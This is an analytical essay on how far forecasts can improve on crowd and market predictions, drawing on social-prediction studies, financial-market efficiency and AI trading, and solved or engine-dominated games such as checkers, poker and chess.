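As a check, suppose the AI's log score is 16 points higher than the market's on questions that the market prices at 50%. The AI could do this by sorting the events into two equal groups, one with a 77.5% chance of happening and the other with 22.5%. Of the events that happen, 77.5% would come from the likelier group, so the AI's average forecast for them would be 0.775² + 0.225², or 65%. The table applies the same calculation to each limit. It shows two possible scores for the market because Alexander describes the market's traders as somewhere between the Pros and Samotsvety.

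| Limit | Alexander's figure | If the market scores 50 | If the market scores 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 54% | 56% | 65% |
| 65 | 56% | 64% | 73% |
| 85 | 62% | 81% | 88% |

His percentages are lower than his scores imply, most of all for the chess anchor. The scale may explain part of the mismatch. On yes-or-no questions, a perfect forecaster scores 100 × ln 2, or 69 points, more than one who always says 50%, but his scale puts them 120 points apart. Shrinking the scale to match the 69-point gap, with the market at 50, gives 53%, 58% and 69%. The first matches his figure for the lowest anchor, but the last is still well above his figure for the highest.

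His percentages can also be converted to Brier scores. If a calibrated forecaster's probabilities average 50% and have a variance of v, the forecaster's Brier score is better than that of a constant 50% forecast by v, and the average forecast for events that happen is 50% plus 2v. His figures of 54%, 56% and 62% correspond to room of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06. Even the smallest is twice the room in the first section's worked case.

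But that is the room for improvement at a price of 50%, where it is largest. The average would be much smaller because many questions, including half of ForecastBench's market questions, have prices near 0% or 100%.

An argument of this kind can show what a given ceiling would be worth in practice, and that another advance of ordinary size would be enough to produce a noticeable lead over people. It can't show where the ceiling is, because nothing about chess or football determines how predictable a coup or an election is. The answer also depends on which earlier advance is used for comparison, and there is no rule for choosing one.

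### Attempts to measure the limit directly

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, which tested how well researchers could predict social outcomes from a large amount of data. The data came from a survey that had followed more than 4,000 American families since a child's birth. The organisers gave researchers nearly 13,000 variables collected up to the child's ninth year, and six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. The task was to predict the same outcomes, which included school grades, eviction and material hardship, for the remaining families.

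The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams and scored them by R², which is 0 for predicting the average for everyone and 1 for perfect predictions. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means that the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from predicting the average for everyone. A regression using four variables picked by an expert did almost as well as the best entries. The teams also tended to make the same mistakes, since the error depended far more on the family than on the method.

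One failed attempt to beat a baseline proves little, as the third section explained. The 160 failed attempts here are stronger evidence, but they are a guide only to the ceiling for this survey and this sample. About 2,000 families is a small sample for learning how thousands of variables interact, so the same survey with a million families might have supported better predictions. The survey also stopped six years before the outcomes, so it could not record a parent's new job or a good teacher in between. A caseworker who visited each family every month might do much better.

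In *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and colleagues used a large dataset to predict how widely Twitter posts would spread, based on the poster, the content and the poster's past posts. Their best model explained less than half of the variation in spread. Most of its predictive power came from the poster's past success, and details of the content added little.

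They then simulated posts spreading through an artificial network, where they could launch the same post many times. Good predictions were possible when the posts were all alike and the forecaster knew their appeal exactly. A small error in judging a post's appeal, or a little variation between posts, lowered the limit on accuracy considerably. The researchers concluded that the realistic limit was not far above what their model had achieved.

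The simulation shows how a system can be unpredictable in practice without being random at every step. People see what others have already shared, so small early differences grow. Elections and wars may work partly this way, although a simulated network represents them much more crudely than it represents Twitter. Duncan Watts worked on both this study and the 2010 study of markets, so the two are less independent than they look.

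Both studies tested statistical models on large numbers of similar cases. Pros and bots forecast unusual events one at a time and can read the news until the question closes, so they have much more information about each event. The studies make it plausible that distant social outcomes can be predicted only with low accuracy, but they don't show how much of the Pros' remaining error on next month's events is irreducible.

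### Why the time horizon matters

The Metaculus contests cover a short period. All the scored spring questions resolved between January and May 2026. A forecaster's accuracy generally falls as the event gets further away, and so does the highest accuracy anyone could reach.

Suppose a candidate leads by four points, but the crowd thinks she leads by only three. Her lead changes at random each month with a standard deviation of two points, so the total change after t months has a standard deviation of 2√t points. The chance that she is still ahead depends on this standard deviation and her starting lead.

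| Months ahead | True chance that she still leads | Best expected Brier score | Crowd's room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 84% | 0.133 | 0.005 |
| 16 | 69% | 0.213 | 0.002 |
| 64 | 60% | 0.240 | 0.001 |

As forecasts reach further ahead, the best possible score gets steadily worse and approaches 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%. The crowd has the most room to improve between the shortest and longest forecasts. One month ahead, even a crowd that misjudges her lead is nearly right, and after five years the error hardly matters because so much else will have changed. If real events behave like this, Reeves is right about the distant future, and the best place to look for an advantage over the crowd is in forecasts a few months ahead.

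Real forecasts show the same decline, though they can't show how much of it is due to the limit and how much to forecasters' own errors. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who co-led the Good Judgment Project, found in an earlier study that experts' accuracy on politics and economics fell close to chance about five years out. But in *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner report that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead, so ordinary forecasters' accuracy at 300 days was well below the limit.

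EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts, with horizons from hours to years, in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened. This doesn't show how near the forecasts are to the limit, because calibrated forecasts can still leave a lot of room for improvement.

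The candidate's lead changes through shocks that haven't happened yet, so nobody can know them in advance. Other long-range questions depend mostly on existing facts that people understand badly, as Alexander suggests about AI and jobs. The ceiling on accuracy for those questions may stay high for decades, and the room above today's experts may be largest there, where no contest has yet had time to measure it.

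## Financial markets: small predictive edges and large profits

People have tried harder to beat share prices than any other combined judgment, because doing so makes money. A share's price reflects what traders together think the company's future payments are worth today. Knowledge at Wharton explains that economists call a price efficient if it already reflects all the available information. Someone with only that information can then expect to earn no more than the ordinary return for holding a risky asset. Efficiency, like a ceiling, depends on which information is considered, so a price can be efficient for public facts and still leave insiders plenty of room to profit.

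### Why some room has to remain

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) concludes that prices cannot be perfectly efficient while information is costly. If prices already reflected everything anyone could find out, nobody could earn back the cost of research, so everyone would stop doing it. Prices would then reflect no research, and someone could profit by starting again.

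Their model has one risky asset. Anyone who pays a cost c learns part of its payoff in advance, and nobody can learn the rest. Traders who don't pay see only the price, which rises when the informed traders buy. But the price also moves with random changes in the asset's supply, and the uninformed traders can't tell the two causes apart. People switch to whichever group is better off until the two do equally well after the cost of the research. At that point

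(uncertainty left after seeing the price) / (uncertainty left after doing the research) = e^(2ac),

where uncertainty is the variance of the payoff and a is the traders' aversion to risk. The payoffs follow a bell curve, so the gap in expected log score between the two groups is half the logarithm of this ratio. The room above the price is therefore exactly a × c nats.

For example, suppose traders would only just accept a coin toss to win $1 million or lose half a million. Their risk aversion, a, is then roughly one in a million per dollar. If the research costs $200, the room is 0.0002 nats, which means that predictions from the research have a correlation of 0.02 with the market's surprises.

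Halving the cost halves the room. More random trading does not change the room, because noisier prices attract more researchers until it returns to a × c. Grossman and Stiglitz proved this only for a simple market in which all traders are alike. In a real market, a firm that does research more cheaply than its rivals can keep a profit. The argument also covers only information that someone already knows how to buy, so it does not limit what an untried method might find.

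### How a correlation of 0.02 becomes a large profit

By the usual measures of accuracy, a correlation of 0.02 between forecast and actual share returns is almost worthless. A forecaster with that correlation would get the direction right about 50.6% of the time. Compared with always saying 50%, that improves the Brier score by 0.00004, about 1/250 of the room for improvement in the first section's worked case.

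Profit also depends on how many bets the forecaster can make. Richard Grinold published the standard rule in 1989:

information ratio ≈ correlation between forecast and outcome × √(number of independent bets a year).

The information ratio is an investor's average return above a benchmark, divided by the volatility of that excess return. The rule can be derived by considering an investor who stakes money in proportion to each forecast and measures each outcome in units of its typical size. If the correlation between forecasts and outcomes is 0.02, the average profit per bet is 0.02, with a standard deviation of about 1. Over 2,500 independent bets, the expected profit is 50. The standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of bets, so it is also about 50, and the ratio is about 1.0.

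An investor with an information ratio of 1.0 would trail the benchmark in about one year in six, but in fewer than one decade in a thousand. Proving that skill would still take about four years, the time needed for the average excess return to reach twice its standard error.

*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) converts these correlations into information, and a correlation of 0.02 equals 0.0002 nats per bet. The 0.001 nats of information that language models added to the market price on ForecastBench would allow a ratio of up to 2.2 before costs on 2,500 independent contracts a year. Nobody could have earned that on ForecastBench, because the prices the models saw were ten days old, but the calculation shows how little information a good trading business needs.

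The rule depends on strong assumptions. The table shows what happens to the ratio of 1.0 when one of them fails.

| Change | Information ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| The results of any two bets have a correlation of 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Skill varies from month to month, with a standard deviation of 0.07 | 0.7 |
| The investor adds 2,500 bets on which the forecasts are worthless | 0.7 |
| Trading costs take half of the average profit | 0.5 |

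The rule's most important assumption is that the bets are independent. If the results of every pair of bets have a correlation of 0.01, the ratio can never exceed 0.2, however many bets the investor makes. Kraut, Michaud and Michaud (2005), in *Information Ratio of Factor Based Alpha*, derive a similar upper bound for investors whose stock picks all depend on the same few factors. When skill varies over time, *Active Risk and Information Ratio* recommends dividing the average correlation between forecasts and returns by its standard deviation. *Quant 4.0* (2023) warns that a trader who lowers the bar to make more bets usually lets in worse ones. The rule also assumes that the investor sizes every bet correctly.

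Trading costs can wipe out the profit. If a share typically moves 2% in a day, a trader whose forecasts have a correlation of 0.02 with actual returns earns about 0.05% of the money at stake before costs. If buying and selling costs that much, the trader makes nothing. Two traders with identical forecasts can therefore have very different profits if their costs differ.

### Most professional funds trail the index

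*SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that 67% of actively managed funds investing in large American companies did worse than the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, compared with 79% in 2025. Fees explain only part of this underperformance. Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty, in *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard*, found that 87% of equity mutual funds trailed their benchmarks after fees over the ten years to the end of 2025, and 71% trailed them before fees. For accounts run for large institutions, the figures were 80% after fees and 72% before.

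Their employer, S&P Dow Jones Indices, sells the indices that did well in the comparison, but other counts give similar results. According to InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* (2026), only 5% of funds that pick fast-growing large companies both survived the past ten years and beat their passive benchmark.

These percentages make managers look worse at forecasting than they are. Suppose an index holds ten shares in equal amounts, and one doubles while the others stay flat. The index gains 10%. Funds that each pick three of the ten at random also gain 10% on average, but 70% of them miss the winner and trail the index. When a few giant companies drive the market, most funds can trail it without any lack of skill.

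Persistence is a better test of skill, because luck should not last. In S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2024*, fewer funds stayed in the top half of the rankings for five years than would be expected by chance. The typical professional therefore adds little or no information to the price, though this does not show how much the best possible investor could add.

### The Medallion fund

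The best-known evidence that market prices leave room for better prediction is the record of the Medallion fund, run by James Simons's firm Renaissance Technologies. *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims* (Whyte, 2020) gives the fund's returns from 1988 to 2018, which became public in a 2019 book by Gregory Zuckerman. They averaged 66% a year before fees, with no losing year. If gains and losses had been equally likely each year, the chance of 31 straight gains would have been about one in two billion. The figures don't come from audited public accounts, but a US Senate panel found that 60 option contracts with two banks had earned Medallion about $34.2 billion, according to Accounting Today's *Renaissance Avoided More Than $6 Billion Tax, Senators Say*.

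Robert Mercer, who used to help run the firm, reportedly told a friend that Medallion was right on 50.75% of its trades. If wins and losses were the same size, that is a correlation of 0.015, and about 4,400 independent trades a year would give a ratio of 1.0. The firm's funds made more than 100,000 trades a day, according to Senate testimony published by the Tax Policy Center. If all of those had been independent, the ratio would have been about 75. That is implausibly high, which means many of the trades must have been parts of the same position or bets on the same thing.

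The finance professor Bradford Cornell compared Medallion's returns with those of a perfect market timer. An investor who knew every month in advance whether shares would beat Treasury bills, and always held the better of the two, would have turned $100 into $331,288 over Medallion's 31 years. At Medallion's reported returns, $100 would have become almost $399 million. Borrowed money helped, but the comparison also shows how much the number of bets matters, since Medallion applied a slight edge to millions of trades while the market timer made only one decision a month.

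Nobody could have earned the $399 million, because the strategy works only with a limited amount of money. Each purchase pushes up the price of the next one, so a bigger fund gets worse prices. Medallion has taken no outside money since 1993, and it pays out its profits to stay at about $10 billion. According to The Economist's *A life’s rich tapestry*, mispricing is larger over short periods, but less money can profit from it. Renaissance's funds for outsiders trade over longer periods and have had ordinary results. In 2018 Medallion gained 76%, while two of the outside funds gained 8.5% and 3.2%. One of those two was up only 2.34% for 2025 by the end of November, according to *Renaissance’s Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November* (Taub, 2025).

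Medallion's 76% gain on $10 billion was $7.6 billion, or about 0.025% of the value of American shares at the time. Its profits show that it was possible to improve on market prices, but they are compatible with prices that are very close to efficient.

### What happens when a signal becomes public

If a profit comes from mispricing, it should shrink once other investors learn about the mispricing. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tested this on 97 published signals, such as a company's size or its share price's recent rise. For each signal, they simulated buying the fifth of shares with the best predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the worst. They compared returns during the years the original researchers had studied, in the gap between those years and publication, and after publication.

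The average signal earned 0.582% a month in the years originally studied. Its return was 26% below that level between the end of those years and publication, and 58% below it after publication. Most investors had not read the research before it was published, so the first drop mainly reflects luck in the original results. The researchers treat 26% as an upper limit on the effect of luck, because some traders probably knew about the signals early. That leaves a fall of at least 32 percentage points due to publication.

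Trading in the affected shares rose after publication, and so did bets against the shares that ranked worst on the signals. This helps answer an old objection to evidence of this kind, that a signal may earn high returns only because it picks risky shares. If that were so, publishing the signal would give nobody a reason to trade differently. Returns also held up better where trading was expensive, as the cost argument implies.

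On average, about 42% of the original return remained after publication. But almost all of the simulated portfolios gave small companies the same weight as large ones, and shares in small companies usually cost more to trade, so a real investor would have kept less.

### Public information that nobody used

*The Shadow Price of "Public" Information*, a working paper by Ed deHaan, Chanseok Lee, Miao Liu and Suzie Noh, estimates how much fund managers lose by not making full use of public data. The researchers used a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many branching sets of rules. According to CXO Advisory's *“Hire” an AI Analyst?* (2025), they gave the model 170 public inputs and retrained it every year on data up to that point. Each quarter from 1990 to 2020, the model adjusted the holdings of 3,337 American mutual funds, replacing shares it predicted would do badly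 with similar ones it rated higher, while keeping each fund's size and style.

*An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks* (Walsh, 2025) reports that the managers had beaten their benchmarks by an average of $2.8 million a quarter, and that the model's changes added another $17.1 million a quarter. The model's version of the portfolio beat 93% of the managers. The model relied mostly on simple facts such as company size and trading volume, which it combined in complicated ways. The researchers spent a year looking for a mistake and found none.

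They attribute the gap to the cost of processing data that is free to download, but cost alone looks like a weak explanation for why so few managers did this. For each fund, $17.1 million a quarter is about $68 million a year, which would pay for a very large team of analysts.

Hindsight probably explains part of the result. The random forest method dates from 2001, so no manager could have used it in the first third of the test. Researchers in the 2020s also know which kinds of data turned out to be useful, even if the model is trained only on past data. The simulation also gives the tool to one fund at a time, and as Noh says, much of the advantage would disappear if every investor used it. The result is good evidence that prices in those decades did not reflect some public information, but it greatly overstates what an investor could earn today.

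Real funds provide some support. *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance* (Hu, Rohrer and Zhang, 2025) measured how closely managers' trades followed machine-learning signals. The performance linked to a full machine-learning model was more than twice that linked to simpler linear models, though managers who trade this way may also be better in other respects. The investment newsletter Altimetry describes a Harvard-led study in which a model predicted about 71% of mutual funds' trading decisions, but the other 29% were more closely associated with beating the market. We would expect this if prices already reflect reasoning that a machine can easily copy.

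### Language models as traders

The evidence on language models that trade comes in three kinds. The first is academic tests, which mostly compare the models' forecasts with market prices. In the tests described earlier, the price was more accurate overall than the AIA Forecaster and the *TimeSeek* models. These tests score every question, but a trader can skip those where the market is probably right and bet only where a model does best. For most of the *TimeSeek* models, that was at prices near 50%.

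Live contests are a more reliable test because nobody knows the answers yet. Scott Alexander reports on Astral Codex Ten that a bot from Preseen beat every human in Market Pulse, a Metaculus tournament on financial questions. His best guess is that bots are very slightly better than top human forecasters in finance and very slightly worse elsewhere. Market Pulse rewards accurate forecasts, so winning it does not show that the bot could have traded at a profit.

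The third kind of evidence is trading profits, most of them reported by the founders themselves. Preseen's founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the Kalshi exchange in seven months. FutureSearch claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rises or falls. Alexander believes both claims, but he cites no audited accounts, and founders whose bots lost money have little reason to report their results.

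The Kalshi claim doesn't require extraordinary accuracy. In the first section's example, a contract costs 70 cents and the true chance is 80%, so the forecasts would need to beat the market by only 0.01 in Brier score. A bettor who stakes a third of their money on each such contract, the fraction that makes it grow fastest, earns an average compound return of about 2.6% per bet. Before fees, turning $35 into $2 million at that rate would take about 430 successive bets, or two a day for seven months.

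Finding someone to take the other side of the bets is harder. By the end, a third of the money would come to more than $600,000 per bet, but Alexander says a person can often put in only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. The founder said he could not repeat the feat because he had already used his AI to make the easy profits, and rivals with similar AIs were competing for the rest.

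Dan Schwarz, who runs FutureSearch, is more cautious about what profits prove. In The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he says most AIs making money on the prediction market Polymarket don't forecast better than other traders. They profit by offering to both buy and sell, exploiting price differences between markets, or reacting to news first. FutureSearch publishes its hundreds of prediction-market trades, but Schwarz says profits on so small a sample swing wildly. He also points out that a hedge fund with a working method would keep it secret. The public record may therefore omit the best results as well as the worst.

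AI can also make money just by covering more markets. A person who researches four independent markets a week makes 208 bets a year, and needs a correlation of 0.07 between forecasts and outcomes to reach a return-to-risk ratio of 1.0. An AI that covers 200 independent markets a week needs a correlation of only 0.01, so it could forecast each market much worse than the person and still reach the same ratio.

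### When the model already knows the past

Traders usually test a strategy with a backtest, which runs it on old data. As with past forecasting questions, a language model's training data may include what happened. Suppose a model has memorized whether a share rose or fell in 2% of cases and guesses at random in the rest. It will be right 51% of the time, a correlation of 0.02 between its predictions and the outcomes. With 2,500 bets a year, it would show an information ratio of 1.0 despite having no forecasting skill.

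Telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't help much, because what it knows about later events may still affect its answers indirectly. McCombs School of Business' *Keeping Humans in the Loop* discusses a safer method, in which the model only rates the language of company statements and a separate test checks whether the ratings predict returns. Even then, a model that calls a finance chief's forecast "evasive" may be drawing on later articles about how wrong the forecast was.

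Testing a model only on dates after its training ended avoids the memory problem but leaves very little data. Even a strategy with a true ratio of 1.0 would typically show an excess return of only 0.7 standard errors after six months, too little to distinguish from luck. Developers also replace models every few months, so by the time a live record is long enough to separate skill from luck, the model that produced it is usually no longer in use. A random forest trained only on earlier years, like the one deHaan and his colleagues used, avoids the memory problem, but its design still benefits from hindsight.

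Trying many trading strategies is as risky as trying many forecasting methods. If a researcher tests 100 useless strategies, each on a year of 2,500 bets, the best of them will typically have a ratio of about 2.5.

### Competition between similar AI traders

Cheaper research should leave less room to predict better than market prices. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, that room is proportional to the cost of information, so AI that cut the cost by 90% would remove 90% of the room. Profits per informed trader would fall further because a larger number of them would split the gains from trading against uninformed traders.

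NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026) summarises work by Shuang Chen, Clemens Sialm and David Xu, who classified 7,896 American hedge funds by their strategy descriptions. Before 2017, funds that used AI to generate trading signals beat other funds by about 0.5 percentage points a month. In later years the difference was indistinguishable from zero, even for the earliest adopters. The data end in 2024, so they offer little evidence about the newest language models.

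The AI funds did not reduce each other's profits by making the same trades. The average correlation between two AI funds' returns was 0.021, compared with 0.124 for other funds. One possible explanation is that investors across the market had learned the signals that the early AI funds used. Once prices reflect a signal, no one can profit from it, and each fund's returns depend on its other trades.

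Language models may be different, because many traders can build their systems on the same few models. If most of the money follows systems that overestimate an event's probability by ten percentage points, the price will end up about ten points too high. Anyone with a different method would then have room to improve on the price's Brier score by 0.01, as much as in the first section's worked case, and would have many traders to bet against.

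## Games: teams of humans against perfect or near-perfect play

Games give cleaner measurements than share prices, because the rules are fixed and both sides agree on who won. Nobody knows how close a share price is to the best possible prediction, but for a few games researchers have calculated the best possible play by working through the possible moves, as in the earlier example of a race to three points.

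### Checkers

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, proved that the game ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

To prove that a player can always draw at checkers, researchers worked from both ends of the game. One program worked out the result of every position with one piece on the board, then used those results to solve positions with two pieces, and so on up to ten, for a total of 39 trillion positions. Other programs searched forward from the start until each line of play reached one of those positions. Checkers players must capture when they can, so pieces leave the board quickly and the forward search soon gets down to ten. The search could also skip most of the game, because proving a draw requires only one safe reply to each of the opponent's moves. The researchers examined roughly 10¹⁴ positions,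 about one in five million of those possible in the game.

A player who follows the proof never loses, so the best possible result against a perfect opponent is a draw in every game. The best possible result against a fallible opponent is higher, but nobody has calculated it. The proof does not always show how to win after the opponent makes a mistake.

The best human checkers player, Marion Tinsley, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. In 1992 he narrowly won a match against Schaeffer's program Chinook, and he withdrew from the 1994 rematch because of illness. He probably made more mistakes than his three losses suggest, since a mistake loses a game only if the opponent knows how to punish it. Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers* adds that opponents played dull games against him, hoping for a draw, which gave him fewer chances to go wrong. Even so, his play left very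 little room for improvement.

Combined human judgment came even closer to perfect play than Tinsley did. Grandmasters had believed for decades that checkers was a draw. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared the main lines of their proof with published human analysis, the only errors they found were in the human analysis, and none of them mattered. That analysis combined the work of many people who had as long as they liked to correct each other, while Tinsley had to find his moves during a game.

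### Poker for two players

Poker adds luck and hidden cards. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017; result first published in 2015) describes Cepheus, a nearly perfect strategy for the smallest version of poker that people play competitively, which has two players and fixed bet sizes.

Cepheus came from a program that played against itself. After each round, the program calculated how much better every other choice would have done in every situation, and made the better choices more often in the next round. This took 1,579 rounds and 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 computers.

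Poker results are usually measured in thousandths of a "big blind", the game's basic stake, per hand. The best possible opponent would win an average of 0.986 thousandths per hand from Cepheus. Someone who played that opponent's strategy without error for 12 hours a day over 70 years would play about 61 million hands and still have about a one in 20 chance of finishing behind.

The two ways to measure how far a player is from this ceiling give very different results. Someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors breaks even against a perfect player, who picks at random, but loses every time to an opponent who notices the habit. The table shows both kinds of loss for some earlier poker programs.

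| Program | Loss to the opponent best suited to beat it | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2007 | 276 | 26 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |

Polaris narrowly lost a match against professionals in 2007 and narrowly won one in 2008. If the professionals were about as good as Polaris, they would have lost roughly 25 units a hand to Cepheus. That is a rough guess, because poker results between two players don't reliably predict how either will do against a third. A loss of that size is also too small to notice at the table, since luck alone can shift the average result by 31 units either way even after 100,000 hands.

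Bowling and colleagues also put Cepheus online and recorded its games against visitors. To avoid mistaking luck for skill, they ranked 821 regular players on half of each player's games and measured their losses on the other half. The top fifth lost 87 units a hand and the bottom fifth lost 225. Professionals typically hope to win about 50 units a hand from a weaker opponent, so even the top fifth were probably well below professional standard.

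Conventional wisdom among players was partly right. Most experts thought the dealer should open with a raise instead of matching the stake, and Cepheus almost always does. But some strong players made the maximum number of raises in the first round with many hands, which Cepheus hardly ever does as the dealer, even with two aces. It also folds fewer hands than most people when the dealer raises first.

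### Teams and crowds at the board

Tinsley and the poker players competed alone. In three well-known contests, the human side was itself a combination.

| Contest | Human team | How the team chose its moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garry Kasparov against the World, chess, 1999 | More than 58,000 voters with four coaches | Most votes, with 24 hours per move | Kasparov won in 62 moves |
| AlphaGo against five champions, Go, 2017 | Five world champions | Discussion during the game | AlphaGo won after 254 moves |
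| Magnus Carlsen against the World, chess, 2025 | More than 143,000 players with five coaches | Most votes, with 24 hours per move | Draw in 32 moves |

Only the Go match set a human team against a machine. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had already beaten the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, twice that week. According to the International Go Federation's *Go summit in Wuzhen to keep going*, the five champions never had a real chance. But this was one game in a relaxed exhibition. Even a team that could beat AlphaGo 30% of the time would usually lose a single game, so the result doesn't show how much the players gained by working together.

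The 1999 game was a better test of teamwork, although the opponent was human. Microsoft (1999), which hosted it, appointed four teenage experts to recommend moves. Nielsen, in *Kasparov versus the World*, argues that the World played better than any of its members could have alone. He gives most of the credit to one of the experts, 15-year-old Irina Krush. She collected ideas from the public forum and grandmasters, and published a tree of possible moves with the best arguments for and against each. The World played her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

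One of Nielsen's readers, a strong tournament player, objected that the voters hardly mattered. He thought Kasparov was really playing Krush and a few grandmasters, who had a full day for each move, and that slow games narrow the gap between strong and weaker players. Nielsen replied that many people had made small contributions through Krush. On either account, the credit belongs to the shared analysis before the vote. In an earlier game, where the World team was coordinated differently, the former champion Anatoly Karpov won easily.

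The 2025 draw is weaker evidence of the crowd's strength than the number of players suggests. TarjeiJS notes in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that Carlsen also drew against a crowd in 2002, when he was 11. The 2025 team nearly lost a piece at move five, when 35% of the votes went to a move that would have given it up. The move the team played was only 700 votes ahead, so fewer than 400 voters switching would have changed the team's choice.

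### Why voting on moves helps less than averaging

Averaging works because people's errors partly cancel. Votes on moves don't work like this, because the crowd has to choose one move, and there is nothing halfway between attacking on the left and defending on the right.

If 101 people vote independently on two moves and each has a 60% chance of picking the better one, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If the better move is hard to see and each person has only a 40% chance of picking it, the majority will be right about 2% of the time, and adding more voters makes the mistake more likely. The squared error of an averaged estimate is never larger than the average squared error of the individual estimates, but a majority vote can be right much less often than its typical voter.

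A single bad choice also does more damage in a game than in a set of forecasts. A crowd that gets 98% of its critical decisions right has a 45% chance of getting through 40 of them without a mistake. A forecaster who gets one question in 50 badly wrong can still have a good average score.

Voting removes scattered mistakes. On one move in the 1999 game, 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves, but they did no harm because so few people chose the same one. Voting can fail when many people are drawn to the same mistake, as happened at move five in 2025. A team could instead ask each person to estimate the chance of winning after each candidate move, average the estimates and play the move with the highest average. A few people who saw a disaster coming could then pull down the average for a popular move, though they could still be outnumbered.

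### Chess: the gap in ratings

Nobody has solved chess, which has at least 10⁴⁰ positions, according to ChessBase's *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers*. Most experts believe perfect play leads to a draw. Without a proof, researchers have to estimate how far human players fall short of perfect play, and they commonly do this in three ways.

The simplest measure is the difference in ratings. Chess ratings are set so that a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%, counting a draw as half a win. FlowingData's *Magnus Carlsen chess match against the wisdom of crowds* (2025) reports that the highest human rating is Carlsen's 2882, set in 2014. Public lists rate the strongest chess programs, known as engines, at around 3600. With a gap of about 700 points, the best human should score less than 2%, or about one draw in 30 games.

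That figure is approximate because engines get their ratings almost entirely by playing other engines, so their scale may not match the human one. Ratings also have no fixed maximum, so they can show how far an engine is ahead of people but not how far it is from perfect play.

Rating gaps between engines also depend on the starting position. In the 2025 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, the main contest between programs, Stockfish beat Leela Chess Zero by 36 wins to 21, with 43 draws (My TCEC Experience, *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary*, 2025), a gap of about 50 rating points. The organisers choose the opening moves in these finals, and each engine plays both sides of every opening. In a faster match without set openings, the same engines drew 99 games out of 100, and Leela won the other because Stockfish ran out of time (Ajedrecista, *Finally LCZero wins Stockfish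 in 100 games match*, 2025). That result implies a gap of 3.5 points in Leela's favour.

Chess engines are still improving in games that start from set openings. Stockfish beat a newer engine, Reckless, by 59 points to 41 in the 2026 final (Blass, 2026, *TCEC S29 Superfinal*). Chessdom reported after the 2025 season that each season's Stockfish was clearly stronger than the last.

### Chess: giving up pieces

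Another method is to remove some of the engine's pieces before the game and see whether people can win. Since 2024, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman and others have run versions of Leela that specialise in such games. Blitz games in the table allow each player about three minutes plus one or two seconds a move, and classical games allow 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move.

| What Leela gave up | Speed | Human side | Human score |
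|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura | 2 out of 16 |
| Rook | Blitz | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 14.5 out of 59 |
| Queen for a knight | Blitz | Jeffery Xiong, the only player to win the challenge | 20 out of 34 |
| Rook | Classical | Club players and masters, average rating 2166 | 9 out of 31 |

Nakamura's result comes from Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, and Xiong's from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). The other two results are in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), which estimates that in classical chess a player needs a rating of about 2400 to break even against Leela with an extra rook, and about 2600 with an extra knight. The very best humans are rated above 2800, so they should usually beat Leela in a classical game if they start a knight ahead. This fits the 2.4-pawn handicap Alexander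 used in his chess analogy for forecasting, since a knight is worth about three pawns.

The version of Leela that gives up a rook played like a human rated 2909 in blitz, but like one rated 2321 in classical games. The best human would therefore need a handicap of more than a rook to break even in blitz, but less than a knight in classical games.

Handicap games are good evidence of how often people make mistakes. A player who starts a rook ahead should win every game with perfect play, so the highest possible score is 100%. The players in Jerusalem scored 29%, 71 percentage points below that. Their accuracy was at least 97% in every game they won, as measured by the site that hosted the games.

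Handicap games are poor evidence of how close an engine is to perfect play. An engine that starts a rook down is losing whatever it does, so a perfect strategy like the one for checkers would give it no reason to prefer one move to another. The chess engine Leela wins by choosing positions that people find confusing. Sadler, a grandmaster, writes that in these games keeping up the tension matters much more than finding the best moves, and that the engine often has to make its position even worse to create chances. Better training in how to trick people could therefore raise the handicap an engine can overcome without making it any stronger in an even game.

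### Chess: the share of draws

If perfect play leads to a draw, two players who are close to perfect should draw nearly every game. The 99 draws between Stockfish and Leela fit this, as do results in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult engines. The 34th world championship final started in December 2024, and *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) states that 54% of the final's games had finished, all of them drawn.

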